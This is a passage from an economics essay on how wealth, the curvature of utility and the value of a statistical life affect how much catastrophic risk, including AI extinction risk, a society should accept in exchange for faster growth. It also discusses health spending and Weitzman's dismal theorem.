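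If utility has an upper limit, tolerance for catastrophic risk falls towards zero as wealth grows, because a society close to the limit has almost nothing left to gain, even from unlimited consumption. With γ = 2, the highest risk a society at the American average would accept in exchange for infinite consumption is 14.3 percent. This cutoff is 28.6 percent at half the average and 1.4 percent at ten times the average.

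Tolerance can fall even when utility has no upper limit, as it does under log utility. In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2010) models a series of generations. Each chooses how fast consumption will grow, and faster growth raises its chance of dying. If γ is 0.5, ū is zero and the danger is modest, every generation chooses to consume five times as much as the last. If growth carries a risk of extinction, this continues until a catastrophe, which is certain to happen eventually. If γ is above 1, or if utility is logarithmic, generations choose slower and slower growth until it stops.

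Tolerance for risk can fall with wealth even when γ is below 1. In that case v approaches 1/(1−γ) as consumption grows, so it rises if it starts below that limit and falls if it starts above it. If v is 6 today, it rises whenever γ is above 5/6. At γ = 0.9, the cutoff for doubling consumption falls from 10.7 percent at the American average to 9.5 percent at ten times the average, but it never falls below 6.7 percent. With γ at 1 or above, the cutoff eventually falls below any positive level.

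The formula also gives unreliable values of v at low incomes. When γ = 2, v falls below 1 at about 29 percent of average American consumption. Below that level, the formula implies that a person would accept more than a 1 percent risk of death for 1 percent more consumption. Jones explains that a v below 1 makes little sense because life should surely be worth at least the consumption it makes possible. In his 2010 paper, he says the model can ignore the level at which life becomes worse than death because it is very low for plausible parameters. But when γ = 2, that level is a seventh of the American average, which is not low by world standards. The claim that poorer people would accept more risk is therefore more credible for a society at half the American average than for the poorest countries.

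### Spending on health

Economists first used this reasoning to explain medical spending. The United States devoted 5.2 percent of its resources to health in 1950 and 15.4 percent in 2000, while life expectancy rose from 68.2 to 76.9 years. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), Hall and Jones argued that the growth in spending was a rational response to rising incomes, because a person who already has two cars and several televisions gets less from a third car than from another year to enjoy what they have.

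In the simplest version of their model, a person lives x years and has lifetime utility x × u(c). Health spending h raises x, but every dollar spent on health leaves a dollar less for c. The best division satisfies

h/c = (health elasticity) × v(c)

where the health elasticity is the percentage increase in life expectancy that 1 percent more health spending buys. If this elasticity stayed constant, the ratio of health spending to other consumption would rise in proportion to v. Take a society that spends 15 percent of its resources on health and has a v of 6. By the time its other consumption had doubled, it should spend about 28 percent on health if γ = 2, but only 16 percent under log utility.

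Medical spending also has diminishing returns, so in Hall and Jones's model the change in the best health share depends on whether those returns fall faster than the value of other consumption. They estimated the returns for each of 20 age groups and found that returns generally decline with age. In their simulations, the best health share rises over time when γ is 1.5, 2 or 2.5. It falls slightly when γ is 1.01, because v rises too slowly to make up for the diminishing returns. With γ = 2, they projected that the best share would be more than 30 percent by 2050.

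The model explains the trend in health spending better than its level. Hall and Jones used a value of a statistical life of $3 million, which they acknowledge is near the low end of estimates. Raising it to $5 million puts the optimal health share for 2000 at 28 percent, almost double the actual share. Either the country spent far too little on health or the model overstates what people want to spend.

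The evidence from incomes is mixed. Across countries, health spending rises more than in proportion to income, and the health share has risen in nearly every advanced country despite very different ways of paying for care. Within the United States, however, individuals' health spending rises much less than in proportion to their income. Hall and Jones suggest that insurance hides the effect of income by limiting individuals' choices. They also note that well-paid people in sedentary jobs seem to exercise more than badly paid ones, even though their time is worth more. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence, because the two groups may differ in many other ways.

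The same v determines how much people will pay to reduce a risk and how much they must gain before they accept one. If γ is around 2, the reasons for a rich country to spend heavily on medicine are also reasons to refuse a dangerous technology that offers only more consumption.

### When the gain is a longer life

Wealth makes no difference if the technology offers only extra years. In Jones's example of a technology that doubles lifespans, u(c) cancels, so the cutoff is 50 percent for rich and poor societies alike, as long as life is better than death. Hall and Jones also consider people for whom additional years have diminishing value, so that lifetime utility from x years of life is proportional to x^α, with α below 1. The cutoff is then lower (29 percent if α = 0.5) but still the same at every level of consumption.

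The cancellation is only approximate if consumption grows, because the added years come later, when people are richer. In Jones's model of halved mortality with 2 percent growth and γ = 2, the cutoff is 26.7 percent for a society that starts at half the American average and 25.1 percent for one that starts at ten times that average.

Many technologies would both lengthen lives and raise consumption. If γ = 2 and a technology doubles both, the cutoff falls from 58 percent at half the American average to 54 percent at the average and just over 50 percent at ten times the average. As societies grow richer, the part of the cutoff that comes from consumption disappears, leaving only the part that comes from longer life. A very rich society might therefore be unwilling to take even a small risk for faster growth but still accept a large one for a cure for ageing.

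### When the catastrophe is a loss of consumption

Wealth also doesn't affect the acceptable risk when the catastrophe destroys a fixed percentage of everyone's consumption and kills nobody. Suppose γ = 2 and a technology either doubles consumption or reduces it permanently by 90 percent. The largest acceptable chance of the bad outcome is 5.3 percent at every level of consumption, because the constant ū cancels, as in any gamble over money alone, and the other term of the utility function changes by the same factor for rich and poor.

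The risk people would accept depends heavily on the type of catastrophe. At ten times the average American income, they would accept up to a 5.3 percent chance of a 90 percent collapse, which would leave them as rich as Americans are today, but only a 0.7 percent chance of extinction. At half the average, they would accept a higher chance of extinction (16.7 percent) than of collapse (5.3 percent), because the formula treats life after such a collapse as worse than death. That result comes from the range of incomes where the formula is least reliable.

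Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this property to distinguish their work on extinction from Martin and Pindyck's research on disasters. When a disaster is equivalent to a proportional cut in consumption, people will give up the same fraction of their consumption to avoid it, however rich they are. Societies in such a model cannot become more cautious as they grow richer.

Martin and Pindyck do include deaths, but they convert them into percentage losses of consumption. They assume that the value of a statistical life is a fixed multiple of a person's lifetime consumption, and they set that multiple at 7. If γ = 2, death is equivalent to losing 87.5 percent of consumption, whether the person is rich or poor. A pandemic that killed a random 5 percent of the population would then do as much harm as a 26 percent cut in everyone's consumption, and one that killed 10 percent would be more than six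 times as bad as a 10 percent cut.

Setting the value of life at a fixed multiple, v, of consumption rules out a wealth effect by assumption. Martin and Pindyck say that their method would be a problem for comparing people or countries with different incomes, but they need only the loss to a population in which everyone starts out equally rich. How tolerance changes with wealth depends on how v changes. If the value of life rises faster than consumption, v rises and richer societies accept less risk for a given percentage gain; if it rises more slowly, they accept more. Published estimates differ on which is true.

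### Would another utility function give a different answer?

If Arrow was right that relative risk aversion rises with wealth, tolerance in societies much richer than the United States could fall much faster than CRRA utility predicts. HET Website gives an example of a utility function with this property, in which marginal utility falls exponentially with consumption. If this function has a curvature of 2 and a v of 6 at the American average, the cutoff for doubling consumption there is 6.7 percent, close to the 7.7 percent under CRRA utility. At ten times the average, the cutoff is about 1 in 850 million, compared with 1 in 139 under CRRA utility.

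Subsistence needs have the opposite effect. If people need a minimum m to live, utility may depend on c − m, their consumption above that minimum, instead of on total consumption c. A given percentage loss of consumption then takes a larger share of c − m from someone close to the minimum, so relative risk aversion falls as people grow richer. Martin and Pindyck considered this approach but rejected it because they saw no obvious way to determine m and because consumption in their model could fall below it.

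A rough calculation suggests that subsistence needs would change the figures but not the pattern. Let m be a quarter of average American consumption, and choose the other constants so that curvature is again 2 and v is again 6 at the average. The cutoffs for doubling consumption are then 18.3 percent at half the average, 7.9 percent at the average and 1.7 percent at ten times the average, compared with 16.7, 7.7 and 0.7 percent without subsistence needs. Tolerance still falls by a factor of more than ten between the lowest and highest of these consumption levels, and utility still has an upper limit.

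New goods pose a more serious problem because they may raise the limit on utility. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses, and thinks that no number of horses could make its middle class as well off as middle-class Americans are today. Not every new product raises the limit, since a loaf twice the usual size provides nothing that two ordinary loaves could not.

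In Trammell's model, a person spreads consumption c evenly over a range of products of size L. When γ is above 1, utility is

U = L × [1 − (c/L)^(1−γ)]/(γ−1)

More of the same products brings utility closer to the limit L/(γ−1), while new products raise the limit itself. To apply the model to extinction, assume that the zero of this formula is also the utility of death, which Trammell does not discuss. Then

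v = [(c/L)^(γ−1) − 1]/(γ−1)

and the risk worth taking for a small percentage gain depends only on consumption per product, c/L. Suppose that γ = 2 and v is 6 today, and that consumption then grows tenfold. If no new products appear, the cutoff for a further doubling of consumption falls from 7.7 to 0.7 percent, as before. If the range of products grows by a factor of 3.2, half as fast as consumption in percentage terms, the cutoff falls to 2.3 percent. If the range also grows tenfold, the cutoff stays at 7.7 percent.

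Trammell draws a similar conclusion about safety spending. In models with a single consumption good, rich people spend heavily on safety partly because so little else is worth buying, and new products would give them more to buy. In a later paper on the subject, whose abstract appears in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Growth models and new goods* (2023), he argues that standard models overstate how far growth will shift spending away from consumption. He also suggests that people who care most about the distant future might want to slow the introduction of new products for a time, although in his model these products are a main source of long-run gains in welfare.

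How quickly new products raise the limit is hard to measure. Trammell proposes comparing people's attitudes to risk with their saving. People act as if γ were high when they choose between safe and risky investments, and as if it were lower when they save for a future in which they expect to be richer. New products could explain the difference, because people who expect better things to buy have more reason to save. If risk choices implied a γ of 2 and saving implied 1, the range of products would be growing half as fast as consumption. But Trammell acknowledges that habits or competition for status could explain the same behaviour. If people get used to whatever they have, or care mainly about having more than their neighbours, doubling everyone's consumption brings little lasting benefit and so justifies little catastrophic risk at any level of wealth.

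Historical estimates do not settle the matter. In *New Goods and the Transition to a New Economy*, Greenwood and Uysal (2004) explain the decline of American agriculture by the arrival of new consumer goods. With this explanation, there is less need to assume subsistence levels or satiation. They estimate that economic welfare in the United States grew by 1.5 to 10 percent a year from 1800 to 2000, depending on the measure. Over that period, the lower rate multiplies welfare by about 20 and the higher rate by about 190 million.

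In Trammell's model, as long as consumption grows faster than the range of products, v keeps rising and tolerance for a technology that only adds consumption still falls towards zero, though more slowly. A dangerous technology might also create new products. If it doubled both consumption and the range of products, it would double utility and justify a risk of up to 50 percent, however rich the society already was, provided that those products would never appear without it.

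## Evidence on curvature, the value of life and attitudes to risk

The risk worth taking depends heavily on γ, which economists infer from choices about work, saving, investment and insurance. Their estimates range from well below 1 to more than 10.

### Curvature from work, saving and insurance

Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, infers γ from how people respond to higher wages. Suppose someone lives on wages alone and their hourly pay rises by 1 percent. Each hour of work now buys 1 percent more, but the worker is also 1 percent richer, which lowers the value of each extra dollar by γ percent. The utility gained from an hour's work therefore changes by about 1 − γ percent. If γ is 3, it falls by 2 percent and people should work much less when their wages rise, but in practice they hardly cut their hours.

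γ could be higher than it appears for two reasons. First, for people with unearned income, a wage rise increases only part of their resources. If unearned income equals half of earnings, as it does in the United States as a whole, constant hours imply a γ of 1.5. Second, people may value consumption more while they are working, but Chetty finds that this effect can only be small, because consumption falls by less than 10 percent when people lose their jobs. Across 33 sets of estimates, his γ averages 0.71 and ranges from 0.15 to 1.78. Assuming the largest plausible effect of work on the value of consumption raises the average to 0.97. For γ to be much above 2, higher wages would have to reduce work more than any of these studies found.

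Chetty's evidence includes the decline in working hours over the past century, so it covers large changes in income as well as small ones. But new products may have kept people working over that period, in which case the evidence would understate the curvature of utility for a fixed range of goods.

Economists also estimate γ from how people save and invest. Someone who saves a dollar gives up consumption now for consumption later, and someone who buys shares accepts a chance of ending up with less. If people choose well, no small change in these choices would raise their expected utility. Economists combine this condition, called the consumption Euler equation, with data on consumption and returns to estimate γ. In *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022) collected 1,021 such estimates from 92 studies. The median was 1.3 in economics and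 18 in finance. After correcting for researchers' tendency to publish large, statistically significant estimates, they estimate a mean of 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance.

The finance estimates are higher because they rely mostly on asset prices. Shares have earned much more than safe bonds even though consumption fluctuates little, and only very risk-averse investors would need such a large premium. If something else explains part of the premium, these estimates of γ are too high. Economists who assume a value of γ often choose a higher one than the evidence supports. In 200 studies that assumed a value, the most common was 10, while the most common estimate was 1.

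Insurance choices also seem to imply a high γ, since many people pay a lot to avoid small losses. But as Matthew Rabin pointed out, a γ high enough to explain this has absurd implications for large gambles. Under CRRA utility, someone who consumes $50,000 a year and refuses an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 must have a γ of about 45. The same person would then refuse an even chance of losing $800, however large the prize. *Consumption Commitments, Unemployment Durations, and Local Risk Aversion* (Chetty, 2004) offers one explanation. People commit themselves to expenses that are hard to change, such as housing, so a moderate loss falls entirely on the rest of their budget. Chetty estimates that γ is about ten times as high for moderate gambles as for large ones. The lower figure is more relevant to a technology that multiplies consumption, because people would then change their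 commitments too.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner use values of γ from 0.7 to 2 and prefer those above 1, which they say reflect most estimates of individual risk aversion. That is a fair reading of the finance literature, but a γ of 1 or slightly less fits the evidence from work better. Since utility has an upper limit only if γ is above 1, the models' conclusions depend heavily on which evidence is used.

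### One number for risk, time and inequality

In the CRRA formula, γ measures how much people dislike gambles, how much they prefer steady consumption to consumption that starts low and ends high, and how much more an extra dollar is worth to a poor person than to a rich one. People may not have the same attitude to all three.

Attitudes to risk and to time appear to imply different values of γ. Economists measure attitudes to time by how far people postpone consumption when interest rates rise. Elminejad and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Havranek that puts this elasticity at about 1/3. In the standard formula the elasticity is 1/γ, so people act as if γ were about 3 when they plan over time, whereas the corrected mean for risk in economics is 1. Elminejad and colleagues therefore do not recommend logarithmic utility, which would set both values at 1.

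To illustrate the effect of separating the two, let γ now describe attitudes to risk alone, and let θ describe attitudes to variation in consumption over time. The planner first uses θ to convert each growing path of consumption into an equally good constant level, and then uses γ to weigh a gamble between those levels and extinction. With an effective discount rate of 2 percent and θ = 1, growth of 2 percent a year is as good as constant consumption at 2.7 times the present level, and growth of 10 percent is as good as 148 times. With θ = 3, these figures are only 1.7 and 3.3, because high consumption in the distant future does little to make up for lower consumption before it. The table gives the resulting risk cutoffs for raising growth from 2 to 10 percent, with v set to 6 at today's American consumption.

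| | θ = 1 (time) | θ = 3 (time) |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (risk) | 36.4% | 9.0% |
| γ = 3 (risk) | 1.0% | 1.9% |

When the two parameters are equal, the results match Jones's model. The combination closest to the economics estimates, γ = 1 and θ = 3, gives a cutoff of 9 percent. That is about a quarter of the cutoff for log utility and almost five times the cutoff when both parameters are 3. With θ at 3, raising γ from 2 to 7, the range of estimates from finance, lowers the cutoff from 4.1 to 0.1 percent.

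Separating risk aversion (γ) from the preference for steady consumption (θ) also changes the case of infinite consumption. If infinite consumption begins at once, a planner with γ = 1 still accepts any risk short of certain extinction. But if it begins after ten years of ordinary growth and θ = 3, the planner accepts a risk of at most 5.7 percent, because no later abundance can fully compensate for the first ten years. A strong preference for steady consumption can therefore limit the risk worth taking even when risk aversion is too weak to do so.

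Inequality matters when the gains are uneven. *The Economics of p(doom)* includes a general measure of welfare with a separate parameter for aversion to inequality. Suppose half the population consumes half the average, the other half consumes one and a half times the average, and a technology doubles the consumption of the richer half only. Average consumption rises by 75 percent, but a planner whose aversion to inequality is 2, on the same scale as γ, would value this the same as a 14 percent rise in everyone's consumption. If everyone's consumption grows by the same percentage, the size of the gain doesn't depend on this parameter.

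### What people pay for safety

The other main input is v, which economists derive from the value of a statistical life (VSL). The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* explains two ways to estimate the VSL. Economists ask people in surveys what they would pay for a small reduction in risk, or they observe what people accept in practice, such as higher pay for a more dangerous job. Extra pay of $850 a year for an additional 1 in 10,000 risk of death implies a VSL of $8.5 million.

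The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, part of the same 2025 review, gives the same value for the United States. That compares with $8.4 million for the European Union, $7.1 million for OECD countries together and $2.7 million for the world, all in 2022 dollars. The US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million is much higher than the OECD's US value, and inflation and growth since 2022 explain only part of the gap.

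With the $56,000 consumption figure from Jones's 2025 paper, the OECD's American value implies a v of about 3.8. This is slightly too low because the two numbers come from different years. Peter Klenow and co-authors put v at about 5 for Americans in 2019, compared with 6 in Jones's calibration. For large gains, these differences matter less than the uncertainty about γ. In Jones's model with γ = 2, lowering v from 6 to 5 raises the cutoff for infinite consumption from 7.1 to 8.3 percent, and a v of 3.8 raises it to 10.4 percent. Lowering γ to 1.5 instead raises it to about 17 percent. For small gains, γ hardly matters, but the decision can depend on v. A society should accept a 1 in 550 risk of extinction for a permanent 1 percent rise in consumption if its v is 5, but not if its v is 6.

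### How the value of life changes with income

The wealth effect depends on whether the value of life rises faster than consumption. Researchers usually report the income elasticity of the VSL, η, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 percent. If consumption keeps pace with income, v rises when η is above 1 and falls when it is below 1.

The elasticity also contains information about γ. For a given number of remaining years, the VSL is proportional to u(c)/u′(c). When consumption rises by 1 percent, utility rises by 1/v percent and marginal utility falls by γ percent, so the ratio rises by the sum of the two:

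η = γ + 1/v

Louis Kaplow used reasoning of this kind in 2005 to place a limit on γ. If v is 6, a γ of 2 implies an η of about 2.2, and a γ of 3 implies an η of about 3.2.

Most estimates are far lower. *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Aldy, 2003) reviewed more than 60 studies of the extra pay or lower prices that people accept for a risk of death, and found an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.6. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) found similar values within the United States but slightly more than 1 elsewhere. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) found an elasticity of about 1 in surveys, or less after controlling for other differences between studies. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, the newest and largest analysis, draws on 3,870 estimates from 49 countries.

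| Source | Comparison | η | γ implied if v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viscusi and Aldy | Market choices, ten countries | 0.5–0.6 | 0.3–0.4 |
| Viscusi and Masterman | Within the United States | 0.5–0.7 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Masterman and Viscusi | Surveys, with controls | 0.65–0.80 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Masterman and Viscusi | Surveys, without controls | 0.94–1.05 | 0.8–0.9 |
| OECD | All studies | 1.0–1.1 | 0.8–1.0 |
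| OECD | Low- and middle-income countries | 1.2–2.1 | 1.0–2.0 |

Taken at face value, these figures suggest that γ is below 1 in rich countries. Utility would then have no upper limit, and v would rise slowly or fall with income. This agrees with Chetty's results from labour supply but conflicts with Hall and Jones's explanation of health spending, which depends on v rising quickly.

The implied γ may be too low. The formula requires the elasticity with respect to consumption, while most studies measure income. If consumption rises by only 0.7 percent when income rises by 1 percent, an η of 1 for income becomes about 1.4 for consumption, and the implied γ rises from 0.8 to about 1.3. Low elasticities also give strange results for poor countries. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, report that American agencies typically assume 0.4 to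 0.6 and find these values nonsensical for much poorer populations. In a country with a fiftieth of American consumption, an elasticity of 0.5 would make v 42, so a person with 40 years left to live would pay 1.7 years' consumption to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. Higher elasticities can make v too low. At 1.5, v would be 0.85 in the same country, and life would be worth less than the consumption it makes possible.

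A single elasticity may therefore not hold across all incomes, so the OECD recommends 1 as the standard assumption but suggests checking results with 0.5 in rich countries and 1.5 in poorer ones. Direct evidence from poor countries is scarce, so *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates its interim values for health policy from elsewhere.

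For a society deciding about a future technology, changes over time matter more than differences between countries, but the evidence on them is the weakest. When the OECD compares values within the same country over time, it obtains an income elasticity of 1.6, with a confidence interval from −1.5 to 4.8 that excludes almost no plausible value. Under the OECD's standard assumption, a tenfold rise in income would make the VSL ten times as high, whereas with γ = 2 and v = 6 today, the same rise would make it 115 times as high.

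Even an elasticity of 1 over time would not show that γ is below 1. In Trammell's model of new products, v stays constant if the range of products grows as fast as consumption, whatever the value of γ. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) uses this idea to measure living standards. Since the VSL is lifetime utility divided by marginal utility, the growth rate of lifetime utility is the growth rate of the VSL plus that of marginal utility. Trammell and Jones infer the growth rate of marginal utility from interest rates and the rate of time preference. They estimate that lifetime utility in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas a fixed log or CRRA function implies that it roughly doubled. They suggest that new and better goods have raised the upper limit on utility.

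Their estimate is sensitive to the interest rate. An error of one percentage point in the rate changes the yearly growth of utility by one point, and a rate 4 points higher would turn the fivefold rise into a fall of more than half. The VSL series also grows unevenly. In Trammell and Jones's slides, it grows by 2.2 percent a year after inflation from 1940 to 2024, about as fast as consumption, but by only 0.4 percent a year after 1980. The series switches then from historical wage studies to the official government value, which may account for some of the slowdown.

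### From a risk of 1 in 10,000 to a risk of 1 in 20

The choices of workers and drivers show what they want in return for accepting a very small extra risk of death, about 1 in 10,000. Using those choices to judge a 5 percent chance of extinction means extending the results to a risk 500 times as large. The simplest method is to multiply the VSL by the risk. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's 2025 paper, describes this calculation for a 1 percent risk, where a VSL of $10 million implies that each person would pay $100,000 to avoid it. For a 5 percent risk, the same method gives $500,000, or about nine years of consumption.

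With v at 6, multiplying v by the risk implies that people would permanently give up 30 percent of their consumption to avoid a 5 percent risk. The full expected utility formula gives somewhat smaller answers, because each further sacrifice hurts more than the last. It gives 26 percent for γ = 1, 23 percent for γ = 2 and 21 percent for γ = 3, so extrapolating from small risks works fairly well for estimating what people would give up.

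It works much less well for the amount they would need to be paid. The table gives the permanent rise in consumption that would make an average American accept a one-time risk of death, again with v = 6.

| Risk of death | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 37% | 46% | 65% |
| 10% | 95% | 200% | No rise is enough |

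Observed choices determine the first row, where all three utility functions agree. The lower rows depend increasingly on γ, which economists have to estimate from other behaviour. Even with a good estimate of the VSL, the gain that would justify a 10 percent risk could therefore still fall within a wide range.

The value of survival may also depend on how close the danger is. Bauer, Lakdawalla and Reif, in *Mortality Risk Insurance and the Value of Life*, find that treating an illness can be worth up to five times as much as preventing it, even when both extend life by the same amount. If so, a value based on healthy people's choices about remote dangers could be too low for a society that faces a large and immediate one. Wage studies also cannot measure how much people would value preventing the loss of their family, friends and country along with their own life, because someone who accepts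 a dangerous job expects the others to survive.

### What surveys reveal about catastrophic risk

Asking people directly would avoid some of this extrapolation. In the SIEPR article, Jones describes people with log preferences as "willing to take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone" for a 50-fold increase in consumption. He derives this willingness from the utility function in his model, not from a survey of real people.

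Surveys have mostly measured how concerned people are. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reports that in its survey 59 percent of Americans agreed and 26 percent disagreed with a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People with almost any tolerance for risk could agree, since even someone who would accept a 10 percent risk of extinction for enough consumption would prefer a smaller risk.

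Newer studies find that people worry more about other harms from AI than about catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Neuroscience News reports three experiments in which 10,800 participants saw headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits of AI. They were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. People may respond this way because they consider extinction unlikely or find it hard to imagine, but neither reason implies that they would accept a known 5 percent chance of it.

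Answers to even a question about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks would reflect both beliefs and preferences. Suppose one person has a γ of 1 and another a γ of 3, and both expect a technology to double consumption. The first should accept a risk of up to 10.4 percent and the second up to 5.9 percent. If the first believes the risk is 15 percent and the second believes it is 2 percent, the first will oppose the technology and the second, who is more averse to risk, will support it. Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Greater enthusiasm in a poorer country could reflect the higher tolerance for risk that the models predict, or a belief that the technology will bring more benefits there.

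A survey could separate the two by stating both the gain and the danger. It might offer respondents a permanent doubling of everyone's income with a 1 percent chance that everyone dies, then vary the probability until they change their minds. Repeating the question with a larger gain would test whether their tolerance for risk levels off, as it should if utility has an upper limit. A version in which each person independently faces the same chance of death would show whether respondents treat extinction as worse than an equal number of expected deaths.

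## Extreme losses and the lower end of the utility scale

CRRA utility with γ above 1 is bounded above but not below. With γ = 2 and v = 6, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's American average. The formula treats life below a seventh of that average as worse than death. Utility falls to −3 at a tenth of the average, −93 at a hundredth and −993 at a thousandth, so a planner who uses this formula fears extreme poverty more than extinction.

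### Collapses that leave survivors

Suppose a technology either makes consumption infinite or permanently cuts everyone's consumption to a fraction c of the present American level, killing nobody. The planner breaks even when

(1 − p) × 7 + p × (7 − 1/c) = 6

which simplifies to p = c. The largest acceptable chance of a collapse is thus 10 percent if people keep a tenth of their consumption, 1 percent if they keep a hundredth, and 0.1 percent if they keep a thousandth. For extinction it is 14.3 percent. This planner would rather run a 14 percent risk of killing everyone than a 2 percent risk of leaving everyone alive with a hundredth of what they have. With γ = 3 the rule becomes p = c², and the acceptable chance of a fall to a hundredth is 1 in 10,000.

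The formula has equally strange implications for people who are already poor. Someone who consumes a fiftieth of the American average has a utility of −43, so a planner who adds up utilities would count that person's death as a gain about seven times as large as the loss from an average American's death. Doubling the same person's consumption would add 25 units, four times the utility of an average American life. The planner would therefore work hard to make the poorest people richer but would not try to keep them alive. The poorest people do not see their own lives this way, which is another sign that the formula is unreliable at very low incomes.

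### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that the missing floor can dominate an entire cost-benefit analysis. His model has a present, in which consumption is 1, and a future about two centuries away, in which it is C. He works out how much present consumption society should give up for one extra unit that is certain to arrive in the future. This sure unit is a simple form of insurance, since it is worth most if the future turns out poor. Its value is

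β × E[C^(−γ)]

where β discounts the future and E denotes the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

Let y be the logarithm of C, so that marginal utility is e^(−γy). If y follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the value of the sure unit is β × e^(−γμ + γ²s²/2). This value is finite because the normal distribution has thin tails, so as outcomes get worse, their probability falls faster than marginal utility rises.

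But society doesn't know s, which measures how widely outcomes can vary, and has to estimate it from n observations and a prior belief. Weitzman uses a prior proportional to s^(−k). Averaging over the possible values of s fattens the tails, because even a small chance that s is large makes extreme outcomes far more likely. The normal distribution becomes a Student-t distribution, whose tail shrinks only as fast as 1/|y|^(n+k). Marginal utility grows exponentially as y falls, and an exponential eventually outgrows any power, so expected marginal utility is infinite. Society should then pay almost anything for the first small amount of insurance.

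More data makes n larger and the tail thinner, but no finite amount is enough. Weitzman calls this result the dismal theorem. It holds for any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above some positive number as consumption approaches zero, which includes CRRA utility even when γ is below 1.

This numerical example compares a normal distribution with a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom to show how the tails matter. Both are centred on no change in consumption and have a standard deviation of about 1.4 halvings of consumption. The last two columns give the chance of a fall at least as deep as the one in that row, multiplied by marginal utility at that depth, with γ = 2 and present marginal utility set to 1. Such falls add at least this product to expected marginal utility.

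| Consumption falls to | Marginal utility | Chance, thin tail | Chance, fat tail | Product, thin | Product, fat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 or less | 16 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 17 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 1/16 or less | 256 | 1 in 430 | 1 in 120 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 1/64 or less | 4,096 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 520 | 0.05 | 8 |
| 1/1,024 or less | about 1 million | 1 in 1.3 trillion | 1 in 3,600 | under 0.000001 | 295 |

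Expected marginal utility is 6.8 with the thin tail, because deeper falls soon add almost nothing to the total, but it is infinite with the fat tail, because the products of probability and marginal utility keep growing as the falls deepen.

Weitzman does not think that every danger deserves this treatment. He lists biotechnology, nanotechnology, pandemics, asteroids and runaway computer systems among the disasters to which the theorem might apply, but considers climate change the most worrying. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so n is high in that case. The theorem applies most strongly where there is little experience and nobody knows how large the losses might be. Many new technologies fit that description, although Weitzman argues that natural selection provides some reassurance about genetically modified crops.

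### Do the conditions for the theorem hold?

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agrees that the choice of probability distribution matters but concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) examines these conditions and finds that some are fragile. For example, Weitzman's prior is itself fat-tailed, whereas the principle of maximum entropy, a common alternative method for representing ignorance, gives an exponential prior, and the resulting distribution has a thin tail.

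Physics may also limit the tail. In a simple climate model that Millner describes, a more sensitive climate takes longer to reach its final temperature, so warming by any given date has an upper limit. But this does not put a lower limit on consumption. Economists' usual damage formulas leave people with something to consume even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption instead falls to zero at some temperature that has any chance of occurring, even one in a trillion, expected utility is minus infinity whenever γ is 1 or more. This result does not require a fat tail. Nordhaus's objection therefore weakens Weitzman's argument from fat tails but does not give utility a lower bound.

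Other critics, including Larry Karp, point out that the theorem concerns only the first unit of insurance. Suppose γ = 2, and future consumption has a 99 percent chance of equaling today's and a 1 percent chance of being zero. The first dollar set aside for the future is infinitely valuable. But once society has a reserve, consumption can no longer fall to zero, and each further dollar is worth less. Without discounting, the best reserve is about 13 percent of present consumption, a large share but far from all of it.

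This reply works if the reserve is sure to survive the catastrophe. Millner doubts that climate policy offers such a safe reserve, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time and disaster remains possible under many policies. He considers a case in which the probability of extreme warming T falls like T^(−2) whatever society does. With the damage formula in Nordhaus's own climate model, expected utility is minus infinity under every policy if γ is above 1.5. With Weitzman's steeper damages, the threshold is 1.15. Both thresholds are within the range of γ that economists commonly use.

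Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technicalities. That seems the right way to read the theorem. Its mathematical assumptions are open to dispute, but it correctly shows that an analysis with CRRA utility can depend almost entirely on the outcomes economists know least about.

### Where to put the floor

The most direct remedy is to change the utility function. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck notes that fat tails combined with CRRA utility imply that society should give up close to 100 percent of GDP to reduce emissions. He argues that infinite marginal utility makes little sense, and that if marginal utility is bounded, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

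Weitzman himself needs a limit to obtain finite numbers, and he takes it from the value of a statistical life. He assumes that people die if consumption falls below some level D, and gives death a utility of zero. If v is the value of life relative to consumption, the floor is

D = [1 + (γ−1)v]^(−1/(γ−1))

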